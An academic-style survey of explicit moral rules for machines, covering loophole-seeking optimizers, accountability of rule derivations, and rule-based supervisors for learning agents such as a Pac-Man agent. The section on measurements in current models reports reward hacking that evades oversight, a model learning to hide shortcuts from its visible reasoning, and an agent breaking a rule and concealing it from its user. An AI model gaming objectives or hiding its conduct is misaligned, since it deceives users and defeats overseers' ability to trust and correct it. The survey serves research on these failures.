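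The halting problem rules out a single checker that works for every program. It doesn't prevent designers from proving that a particular program stops, or from adding a timer that makes it stop. In Passamonti's example, the danger comes from making the strike the default. The drone could instead abort the attack if it has no verdict after two seconds. Passamonti could reply that a timer is no substitute for moral judgment, but the designers exercise judgment when they choose the default, and a human officer who runs out of time needs a default too. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards.

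Another reply is that worst cases are not typical. Ordinary switch software has no reason to simulate an arbitrary program and wait for it to stop. Englert and colleagues accept that the undecidable cases may be rare, but they point out that a typical program is surprisingly hard to define, since the proportions depend on how one encodes programs. The reply is also weaker against a saboteur who knew how the guard worked and would deliberately write software that it could not judge.

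Designers can also write the rules in a less expressive logic. Propositional logic and many basic modal logics are decidable. First-order rules are decidable too if they have to hold only for a fixed, finite ward. In a ward of 40 patients, a rule about every patient becomes 40 statements, one for each patient. Checking the rules can still be slow, because ten yes-or-no facts about each of 40 patients give 2⁴⁰⁰ possible situations. Stenseke cites a deontic logic by Governatori and colleagues that is both decidable and efficient, but it applies obligation and permission only to basic statements and their negations. It can represent a duty to tell the nurse, but not a single duty to tell either the nurse or a doctor.

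A more cautious checker accepts only software that comes with a proof of safety, so it doesn't have to judge every program. Englert and colleagues recommend this for autonomous machines. Manufacturers would have to supply a specification, the software, and a proof in a system such as Isabelle that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof always ends, even though the search for one may not.

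Such a checker will refuse some safe software. In the switch case, the guard would detain an honest engineer who couldn't supply a proof, which Englert and colleagues count as a moral failure. But this result follows because the case ties her release to installing her software. A sensible guard could let her go and leave the old lever in place. Refusal is riskier on a hospital ward, where a robot that does nothing until it has a proof may leave a patient without her medicine.

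People may face the same limits. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could always judge the software correctly. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, the theorem applies to the guard too. If it isn't, someone would still have to show that people can solve the halting problem, and a guard reading a million lines of code would probably miss more than a program would. Limited computing power can also improve behaviour. Stenseke describes a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman about a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Perfectly rational players who know the number of rounds betray each other every time, but players with too little memory to count the rounds can end up cooperating.

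Stenseke also suggests that a theory meant to guide action should demand only what the agent can compute, much as "ought implies can" limits duties to what is possible. By this standard, the care robot does nothing wrong if it picks a good plan without comparing all 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans. But the robot's duties then depend on its hardware, so a manufacturer could reduce them by fitting a slower processor. The manufacturer would still have to justify putting that processor in a machine that looks after patients.

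Englert and colleagues worry that governments will use the theorems to excuse an unlawful killing by a weapon as provably unavoidable. The theorems show that no program is right in every case, but they don't show that any particular mistake was unavoidable. A program can always store the correct answer to a single case, so a government would have to explain why its weapon got that case wrong.

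## Strong optimizers and the gaps in explicit rules

A faster processor lets a robot compare more plans, which usually helps. It also makes the robot more likely to find a plan that obeys every written rule and still defeats the purpose of the rules. The danger is greatest when designers tell a machine to maximize something and then list what it may not do:

maximize U(a) subject to a ∉ F₁, a ∉ F₂, …, a ∉ Fₙ,

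where a is a plan, U(a) is its score, and each F is the set of plans that one rule prohibits. The machine may use any plan outside these sets, including plans that no designer thought of.

### Maximizing doses taken

Suppose the care robot's score is the chance that the patient takes her dose, and the robot may not lie or use force. In this invented example, asking her works 60% of the time, explaining what the medicine does works 70%, withholding the television remote until she takes the dose works 90%, and hiding the drug in her food works 99%.

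The robot hides the drug. It tells no lie, because the rule covers only false statements and the robot says nothing. The hospital then adds one ban after another:

| Rules in force | Plan with the highest score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No lies, no force | Hide the drug in her food | 99% |
| The same, plus no hidden drugs | Withhold the remote | 90% |
| The same, plus no withholding the remote | Explain what the medicine does | 70% |

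In the last row, the robot does explain, but only because it has no better-scoring plans left. If a software upgrade lets it consider switching the television off at the wall, and that works 88% of the time, it will do that instead. Penalties have the same weakness as bans, and they must also be large enough to change the robot's choice. A penalty of 0.05 for hiding the drug lowers that plan's score to 0.94, which is still higher than 0.90.

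A robot that could consider only asking and explaining would have passed every test under the original two rules. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a loophole, meaning that it breaks no rule, defeats the rules' purpose and outscores every acceptable plan. If the robot samples plans independently, its chance of finding at least one loophole among n plans is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The program selects the loophole because the loophole has the highest score, not because anything in the program favors evading rules.

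### The genie and the nearest unblocked strategy

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, make the argument by imagining an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in fifty years, collect a set of consistent moral principles from you, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories did exactly as told. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. A machine with the same powers and the goal of minimizing human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one that maximized satisfied desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

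Muehlhauser and Helm trace these results to two properties, the genie's enormous power and its literalness. They expect rules to fail whether designers place them outside the machine's goals or within them. Rules outside the goals are obstacles to achieving them, so the machine could delete the code that contains the rules or build another machine without it. A care robot could similarly get around a rule by asking a visitor to hide the drug. If the rules are part of the goals, designers have to define words such as "harm" and "human" precisely.

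The paper also cites psychological evidence that people don't know their own values. In one experiment, people readily explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected moments earlier. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher doubts that this evidence strengthens the argument. The dose example supports his doubt, since a hospital can know exactly why it bans lying and still write a rule that fails to cover hidden drugs.

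Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". In an example from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Each time the programmers penalize a plan, the AI changes it just enough to escape the penalty. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on their list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign for heroin.

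Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this. The machine must search for plans by their results or in a similar way. The range of possible plans must be too complicated for designers to describe every relevant alternative. And the designers must be unable to define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square is a near-copy of it. All three hold on a hospital ward if its robot is a maximizer. Companies show the same pattern when they obey the letter of a new law but carry on much as before.

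### Faults in the rules and faults in the objective

The dose example contains two mistakes. The hospital wanted to prevent deception but wrote a rule about false statements. It also wanted the patient to accept useful treatment but scored the robot on doses swallowed. The second mistake would cause trouble even if the rule had no loophole. If a doctor cancelled the prescription, the robot would still score a point for getting the patient to take another pill.

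Correcting the objective can make a gap in the rules harmless. If the score counts only doses that the patient knowingly and freely accepts, hiding the drug and withholding the remote both score 0, so the robot explains the drug to the patient without needing a new rule against either tactic. Correcting the rules can also prevent harm from a bad objective, but only if the rules cover every harmful way of pursuing it. Most designers will not fully achieve either correction, since "freely" is no easier to define than "deception".

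### Measurements in current models

Researchers call this behavior specification gaming, or reward hacking when a learned system exploits the way it earns reward. The standard early example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route, so the agent circled the same few targets and never finished the race.

Recent tests use language models and more serious stakes. According to *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, with no special training to do so, each gamed more than half of a set of tasks in which gaming required causing serious harm and evading oversight. In a separate experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to game tasks where the harm was minor, and the rate of successful gaming on serious-harm tasks rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were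 synthetic and similar in structure, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

In one Google training run, a penalty suppressed the wrong thing. It was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

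Signs of gaming in the model's solutions also rose by 26% during the run. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not produce a model for release. The training process found the nearest strategy that escaped the penalty, which was to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

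Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that, even without such an accident, designers cannot count on a model's reasoning to reveal its shortcuts.

These results weaken one objection to the genie argument, which is that Muehlhauser and Helm's genie lacks common sense, whereas a language model can easily explain why hiding a drug in someone's food is deceptive. A model can recognize what a rule requires and still break it. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a Gemini 3 agent that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the agent identified an unambiguous rule and a way to comply, then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. Closing loopholes would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't use one.

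### Ways to close the gaps

Broader rules help. "Do not deceive" covers hidden drugs, and "do not pressure patients" covers the remote. But the program then has to recognize deception and pressure, and a strong search will tend to find the cases it misclassifies. If broader rules make loopholes a hundred times rarer, a robot that compares a hundred times as many plans is about as likely to find one as before. Arbital compares such rules to the word "poisonous", which is short although the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated. The single rule "avoid bad plans" would be enough for a machine with a complete concept of a bad plan.

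Arbital instead recommends forbidding everything by default and listing what the machine may do. A care robot permitted only to ask and explain will explain, but it can't bring the patient a glass of water to help her swallow the pill, because nobody listed that. Permitted acts can also combine badly. If each explanation independently has a 70% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, so a robot that maximizes the number of doses taken will keep explaining until she gives in. The hospital would have to limit the number of attempts too. A list of permissions is still safer in most cases, because an omission from it usually deprives the patient of some help, while an omission from a list of prohibitions can expose her to harm.

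Limiting the optimization itself is harder than it sounds. If the robot picks at random among all plans with at least a 65% chance of success, three of the original four plans qualify, including hiding the drug and withholding the remote.

A better limit is based on what people already do. In quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the machine samples from the best-scoring part of a trusted range of behavior. Suppose that when a patient declines a dose, nurses ask again 50% of the time, explain 45%, withhold something 4% and hide the drug 1%. A robot that samples from the better-scoring half of this behavior explains 90% of the time, withholds something 8% and hides the drug 2%. The robot uses the two bad plans twice as often as the nurses do, but a maximizer under the original rules would hide the drug every time. However, the robot can't do much better than the nurses, and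 it copies some of their bad habits.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano doubts that anyone will build a maximizer with a list of penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". He argues that designers who can't define what they want should build something that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky replies that these alternatives will probably turn out to maximize something too, once someone works out the details.

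Another approach is to forbid plans that work only through the patient's false belief or distress, much as the doctrine of double effect forbids harm as a means. This single rule covers hiding the dose in food, tea or anything else, as well as the case of the remote. But it depends on an accurate causal model. If the model records switching off the television as routine energy saving, it no longer shows that the patient takes her dose because she is distressed.

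### Whether moral duties make a machine safer

Some philosophers think absolute duties would protect people even from a machine with the wrong objective. *Absolutist AI* (2023), by Mitchell Barrington, argues that we may not know what an advanced AI's goals are, so we should make sure there are some things it would never do to achieve them. For example, no number of cured headaches would justify a killing.

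D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, is less hopeful. In an online discussion, D'Alessandro agrees that powerful AI is prone to "rules-lawyering", but the paper mainly concerns machines that sincerely apply a respectable moral theory. Many deontologists hold that reasons not to harm are much stronger than reasons to benefit. Suppose a typical life contains 10 units of pleasure and 3 of pain. If harms count double, the pain weighs 6 and creating that life is permissible, but if they count five times as much, the pain weighs 15 and creating it is wrong. A machine that applies the heavier weighting to every birth may conclude that people should stop having children.

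The machine might refuse to help anyone have children. D'Alessandro replies that people would probably replace a machine that refused too many requests, and that some versions of deontology permit more drastic action. A few philosophers think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to prevent itself from committing more wrongs later. A machine that expected people to use it to settle other galaxies might then disable ten billion people to avoid helping to create 10²³ people.

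This step turns a prohibition into a quantity to minimize, which brings back the optimization that the duty was supposed to restrain. Designers can avoid this step by having the duty limit only what the machine does now. Persuasion is harder to rule out. The machine could try to persuade humanity to go extinct without breaking any duty against force or lying, and D'Alessandro finds no clear line between extremely skilled persuasion and manipulation.

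Other versions of deontology have different problems. Some philosophers deny that many deaths are worse than one, and a few of them would decide which deaths to prevent by flipping a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. That coin would give a one-in-three chance of extinction if the choice were between losing half of humanity and losing all of it.

A designer could add absolute safety rules on top of the moral theory, but would then have to decide how they apply to risk. Almost any action has some chance of seriously harming someone, so a ban on every such risk would stop the care robot from driving down a corridor. If the rule instead permits risks of up to one in 10,000 per action, a robot that takes 30,000 actions at that limit has about a 95% chance of seriously harming someone, even though no single action breaks the rule. A threshold also provides no way to choose between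 options that all exceed it, even if one would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone. Barrington wants a theory that handles both small risks and forced choices, and D'Alessandro notes that no proposal has yet won wide acceptance.

D'Alessandro's worst cases require a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity. A care robot that concluded that having children is wrong could do little more than tell people so. D'Alessandro accepts that deontology may suit less capable or more specialized systems, such as a chatbot that should avoid deceiving its users.

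## Whether written rules make a machine accountable

A rule that fails to prevent harm may still help people find out what went wrong and who should answer for it. Supporters of explicit rules often call this transparency, but the word covers several separate claims:

1. People can read the rules before the machine starts work.
2. Every verdict has a derivation.
3. If a verdict is wrong, people can trace the error to a premise.
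4. People can debate the rules and change them.
5. People can assign responsibility for each rule.

Some of these can hold without the others. For example, a hospital might be able to read the rules of a robot it bought but have no right to change them.

### What a derivation explains

Suppose the care robot has told the nurse about a missed dose, although the patient asked it not to, and she wants to know why. The hospital ranks dangerous missed doses above confidentiality and keeps a list of medicines that patients must not miss. With p for the patient and m for her medicine, the derivation runs as follows:

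| Step | Statement | Source | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines(p, m) | Speech recognition | Did her words amount to a refusal? |
| 2 | Listed(m) | Pharmacy database | Who listed the medicine, and on what evidence? |
| 3 | Declines(p, m) ∧ Listed(m) → Dangerous(p, m) | Hospital rule | Why does the danger depend only on the medicine? |
| 4 | Dangerous(p, m) | Steps 1, 2 and 3 | None |
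| 5 | Dangerous(p, m) → O Tell(p, m) | Hospital rule | Why does safety outrank confidentiality, and who decided this? |
| 6 | O Tell(p, m) | Steps 4 and 5 | None |

The derivation fully explains steps 4 and 6, because each follows logically from the steps it cites. It doesn't explain the other four steps, which the program received as inputs.

The derivation still narrows the search for a mistake. If the robot was wrong to tell the nurse, at least one of the four inputs is false or unacceptable. For example, the software may have recorded a refusal when the patient said she would take the dose after supper. Technicians can correct that entry and run the derivation again to check that the verdict changes. A language model can also give reasons for a verdict, but they may not be the reasons that produced it, so correcting them might not change the verdict.

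An error is harder to trace when the robot wrongly stays silent because nobody wrote an exception for that case. The missing rule does not appear in the derivation.

The hospital could answer some of the open questions by storing an author, a date and a reason with every rule and list entry. But this is ordinary record-keeping, separate from the logic. The hospital could keep similar records about a learned system's training data, though connecting one entry to one verdict would be much harder.

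### Who can read the proof

Singh calls the Kantian system explainable because Isabelle can list the facts a proof uses and construct "human-readable proofs". In the published proof that lying is prohibited, the first step ends with a line that begins

by (smt assms(1) assms(2) assms(5)

This makes Isabelle use an automatic solver to derive the step from the first, second and fifth assumptions and some library facts. An Isabelle user can look up these assumptions and facts, but few patients or nurses could.

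The list of facts helps specialists, who can read the code and discover that the proof uses neither the definition of lying nor the premise about trust. Singh's caption says that the proof relies on both, so readers who depend on the caption get the wrong explanation.

Making machine proofs readable takes further work. In *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs*, Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues describe how Isabelle's Sledgehammer turns proofs by contradiction into direct ones and compresses them. Even specialists can disagree about which proof is easier to understand. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often work with description logics, which are logics for defining concepts. In one comparison, six found the first proof easier to understand, one preferred a more detailed proof, and three saw no difference.

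Putting the rules into words may not help people check them before use. In *STL* (2023), people who checked formal specifications tended to prefer text but did not perform significantly better with it than with raw formulas or tree diagrams. Several said the task was harder than they expected.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test with a rule-following robot. The simulated robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. Its rule against taking goods without paying outranks its rule to bring back as many items as possible, so it buys only the glasses. The researchers divided 89 online participants into three groups. One group read the robot's explanations in plain English, another read them as formulas barely turned into words, and the third read vague replies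 such as "The alternative was impossible."

The plain-English group gave the highest ratings for understanding what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted it more than the group that read near-formulas did, but their trust did not differ significantly from that of the group that read vague replies. The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the robot would do next.

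The translation also changed a rule. The original penalizes the robot for each item it leaves behind, but the English version requires it to leave the store "while holding everything", a change Kasenberg and colleagues accepted to keep the sentences simple. When the user asks why stealing the glasses would have been worse, the robot replies that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. This only restates the ranking, and the patient who asked about step 5 would get the same kind of answer.

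### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

There is little evidence on this question, and it is mostly indirect. The main experiments concern insulin doses, apartment prices and exam questions, and none compares a moral rule system's derivation with a learned system's explanation of its own output.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which people without diabetes were asked to imagine that they had it. A fictitious system advised them on their insulin dose and explained its advice with a rule, with similar past cases, or not at all. In the first experiment, with 45 people, those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, but not significantly better at predicting the advice in new situations. They also felt that they understood the system better, but these ratings did not correlate with how well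 they did on either task.

In the second experiment, with another 45 people, the advice was wrong a third of the time. People who saw rules or past cases followed it more often than people who saw no explanation, though the effect of rules only just reached significance. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four larger experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated apartment prices using a formula that software had fitted to past sales. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a version with only two features were the best at guessing what it would predict.

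The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference.

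For learned systems' accounts of themselves, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics questions with a language model's answers. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each. The third column below follows from the study's other figures:

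| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The group given those arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but its overall accuracy was no higher than that of the group who read the full reasoning. With groups this small, differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

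People's trust in a system is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations given as rules, pictures or plain language all raised trust, and rules did so on five of the questionnaire's six parts. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that some studies found higher trust even when the explanations were incorrect. A 2024 survey cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) found that user studies often give inconsistent results.

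### Contesting a verdict

The patient also needs a way to object. Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds on which someone can challenge such a machine. Here they are for the care robot:

| Ground | What the challenger examines | Possible complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Harmful consequences, broken duties or violated principles | The robot broke a confidence |
| Epistemological | False, missing or biased information | She had postponed the dose, not refused it |
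| Explainable | Whether the machine can explain its decision | She received a proof she cannot read |
| Empirical | Failure in practice, even with correct information | Other patients heard about it and now hide their pills |
| Evaluative | Whether people can give feedback, intervene or override | Nobody could stop the message to the nurse |

The derivation helps with the first two complaints, which concern steps 5 and 1. It doesn't help with the hidden pills, because they result from the robot's policy and don't appear in any of the premises. Whether someone can stop a message depends on how the hospital sets up the robot.

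The framework also covers when in the product's life the challenge comes and whether the effects reach an individual, the people around them, society or the whole world. The challenger assigns the urgency scores, so two people could score the same case differently. Aijaz illustrates the framework with three short cases, including a robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes a pet turtle for a pest, but does not test it on real complaints. Aijaz acknowledges that challenges usually come after release, when a machine may already have made millions of decisions, and that the legal routes are unclear.

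Stored derivations would help the hospital review those earlier decisions. If the pharmacy had listed a medicine by mistake, the hospital could search for every case that used the entry and find the other patients whose confidences the robot had broken.

The hospital can then change the rules. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) extends the shopping robot so that a user can add or remove rules in ordinary English, or ask what would happen under different ones. An ethics committee could use this to see what the care robot would have done if confidentiality had ranked higher. But the hospital would have to control who can make permanent changes. Otherwise the patient could cancel the reporting rule by telling the robot it doesn't have to inform the nurse.

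Knowing who wrote each rule doesn't settle who is to blame. Suppose a pharmacist listed the medicine when the list only triggered extra reminders, and the ethics committee later wrote the reporting rule believing the list contained only life-saving drugs. Each decision was reasonable given what its authors knew, and the harm came from the combination, which nobody had reviewed. The hospital could make one person responsible for approving the combined rules, but it would have to do so before anything went wrong.

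### Long, mistaken and contested rules

One objection is that a large set of rules becomes as hard to understand as a learned system. The apartment experiments suggest that this can happen with only eight features. Participants who saw a formula with all eight and their weights were worse at guessing its predictions than any other group.

A defender can reply that nobody needs to read 2,000 rules to check one verdict, since the patient's derivation used only two. This is a good reply when someone complains about a verdict afterwards, but it doesn't help a committee that has to approve all 2,000 rules in advance. It is also weaker for default rules. If the robot keeps secrets unless one of 300 exceptions applies, its silence depends on none of them applying, and a short derivation leaves most of them out.

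A clear rule can still be wrong. For example, a hospital might write that patients over 80 cannot refuse medicine. Defenders can say that written rules are most useful in such cases, because a patients' group could read the rule and object before the robot applied it. A learned system might treat older patients the same way without containing any such written rule.

That reply holds only if readers notice the mistake, and many people who could see the price of a bathroom did not correct the mistake. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the formula, and those who then saw it corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. Hospital reviewers could likewise judge some unusual cases before they see the rules or the robot's verdicts.

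Visible rules may also make a contested moral theory seem more authoritative. A nurse who reads that the robot has "proved" it ought to report the dose may think the moral question is settled, although the proof only applies the hospital's ranking. The insulin study gives some support to this worry, since people deferred more to advice that came with a rule.

Language models can also give a contested view undue authority, because they write persuasive reasons for their answers. With explicit rules, a hospital can at least label the ranking as its own choice and show what the robot would do under the opposite ranking. The exam study gives modest support for showing both sides, but its questions had known right answers, and there is no known right way to rank safety and confidentiality. A nurse on a busy night shift may not have time to compare two derivations. The hospital might therefore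 show both to the committee that reviews the rules and give the nurse only the verdict and the ranking behind it.

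## Explicit rules around learning systems

A hospital can keep a robot's rules short enough to read if they don't have to control everything the robot does. A learned program can work out how to do the job, while a normative supervisor, a separate rule-based component, limits what the program may do. At each step the supervisor labels the situation, derives the duties in force, and removes or ranks the available actions. Arkin's ethical governor filtered a drone's attacks in much the same way. Recent designs apply such a filter to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards and penalties.

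### A vegan Pac-Man

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor for an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of the 97 food pellets in a maze and another 500 for finishing them, and he loses a point with each move. Two ghosts kill him on contact, but eating a power pellet makes them "scared" for a while, and he can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added one moral rule, which forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts.

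The agent has no action called "eat". It can only stop or move north, south, east or west, so the supervisor needs further rules about which moves count as eating a ghost. The rule for north is roughly

scared(ghost), near_north(ghost), O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north),

where near_north means that the ghost is within one step of the cell to the north. The rule is cautious, because ghosts move at random and this one may go elsewhere.

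The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which combines obligations with default rules. A duty follows if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves the rules forbid, the supervisor removes them, and the learned policy picks the remaining move with the highest expected score. Reasoning time is proportional to the size of the rule set, and the prover rarely handled more than 50 rules, so it needed only about a millisecond per decision.

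Neufeld and colleagues trained two agents for 250 games each and tested them on 1,000. One learned to chase scared ghosts for points. The other used a learning algorithm that did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided both.

| Agent | Rule | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost-chasing | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | About 1,740 |
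| Ghost-chasing | No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | About 43 |
| Ghost-avoiding | None | 90.5% | 1,208 | About 67 |
| Ghost-avoiding | No eating ghosts | 91.4% | 1,217 | About 20 |

The supervisor prevented about 97% of the ghost-chasing agent's violations. The agent's score fell by a quarter, mostly because it no longer earned points for ghosts, but it won as many games as before.

The ghost-avoiding agent did nearly as well with no moral rule. The supervisor's main advantage is therefore that designers can change the rule without retraining the agent. When the rule protected only the blue ghost, the ghost-chasing agent ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games and about 790 orange ones.

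### When every move breaks the rule

Most of the remaining violations happened when scared ghosts trapped Pac-Man from both sides. Stopping doesn't help, because a ghost may walk into him. The supervisor then gives each move a score,

score = rules applied − rules defeated,

where the defeated rules are those the move would override. It passes the moves with the highest score to the learned policy.

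This approach also handles contrary-to-duty obligations. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must be standing still. In one recorded case where Pac-Man was trapped, moving east or west would have broken both rules, while stopping would have broken only the ban on eating ghosts, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

The score counts violations without weighting them by importance, so breaking a prohibition that was written twice would count as two violations. When moves tie, the policy chooses the one with more expected points, which is not a moral reason for eating one ghost instead of the other.

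*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in answer set programming and lets designers rank duties. Each duty becomes a weak constraint, which the solver may violate for a penalty. The solver minimizes penalties at the highest level before considering lower ones. In one version, protecting the blue ghost ranked above protecting the orange one, and the duty to protect the orange ghost lapsed once Pac-Man had eaten any ghost. Over 1,000 games, the agent ate about two blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with about 13 blue and 18 orange when both had equal protection.

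### What a filter cannot plan for

A filter that checks one move at a time can let an agent reach a position where it cannot avoid breaking a rule. Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent this by forbidding Pac-Man to take the power pellets, since he can eat ghosts only after taking one. He ate no ghosts, but he won only 13.9% of his games. The policy had not learned that these moves were unavailable, so its next choice was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost killed him. When the researchers banned him from whole regions around the power pellets, he could not reach all the food and lost every game.

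The supervisor can also miss a violation. In an earlier batch of 100 games, Pac-Man and the blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same time. The ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose the move, so no rule the supervisor could apply forbade it. But the game made the ghost scared before resolving the collision, so Pac-Man ate it.

Exceptions to a rule can give the learner an incentive to break it. In another version, Pac-Man could eat ghosts freely after his first violation. He broke the rule in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra rewards drew the agent into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. However, there were about 43 violations under the original rule, so the difference could be due to chance.

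Later work therefore brings the rules into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives Pac-Man a duty of benevolence. This duty forbids a move only after further rules specify what benevolence excludes. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) trains agents to minimize penalties for violating rules, including duties with exceptions or deadlines. An agent trained this way can take a prohibition into account when planning, but changing the rules may require more training.

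### An agent that learns reasons for its duties

The Pac-Man supervisor mostly prohibits actions, but Dargasz's package-delivery agent can also acquire a duty to interrupt its work. The agent learns default rules and priorities from a moral judge's corrections. If it derives a duty not to push people off the bridge, a filter blocks moves that a trained network rates as too risky. If it derives a duty to rescue someone from the water, a separate network steers the agent until that person is out.

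In the main test, the judge had taught the agent to rank rescue above not pushing. Over 1,000 runs on a small map, the agent delivered every package. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued them each time. It detected a conflict between the two duties in 44 runs, and it pushed someone off the bridge in all of those runs and no others.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and not pushing. That agent also delivered every package and rescued everyone who fell in, but it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there.

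Dargasz regards both habits as overfitting, since real rivers have no fixed drowning spot or drowning time. This is convincing for the drowning spot, but a good rescuer with a moment to spare would also let the person on the bridge pass. The reason-based agent cannot consider this because its reasoning includes neither times nor probabilities.

The agent keeps the same priority even when the danger changes, which is a drawback. Dargasz started 1,000 runs in the middle of the conflict, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When the swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent rescued the swimmer in 761 runs and pushed someone in 456. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it rescued the swimmer in only 413 runs and pushed someone in 450. Dargasz counts it as an advantage that the agent won't reverse its priorities when a risk rises from 10%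 to 11%, but accepts that a larger change might justify doing so.

The trained networks also determine what the duties mean in practice. The judge considered it wrong to step onto an occupied bridge, but the network's training penalized only actual pushes. As a result, the agent stepped onto the bridge, and the judge kept correcting reasoning that was already right.

In another test, the agent had trained with a person standing on the left of two bridges, and Dargasz moved that person to the right one. The agent pushed someone in 438 of 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. Its rule against pushing was correct, but its network didn't classify the move as dangerous. Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the agent then completed only 586 deliveries because its delivery policy still sent it toward the blocked bridge. Retraining both the network and the policy solved the problem.

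### Norms as degrees of compliance

The "mechanical conscience" filter of Batzorig and colleagues corrects an action instead of permitting or forbidding it. It chooses the action u that minimizes

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u),

where u₀ is the planned action, Ψ(u) is the weighted total of violations and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a care robot plans to drive at 1.5 metres per second where the limit is 1, and each metre per second over the limit adds 1 to Ψ. With η = 0.5, the filter slows it to 1.25, which is still too fast. It keeps to the limit only if η is at least 1. Designers who want an absolute prohibition therefore need a different method or a large enough η.

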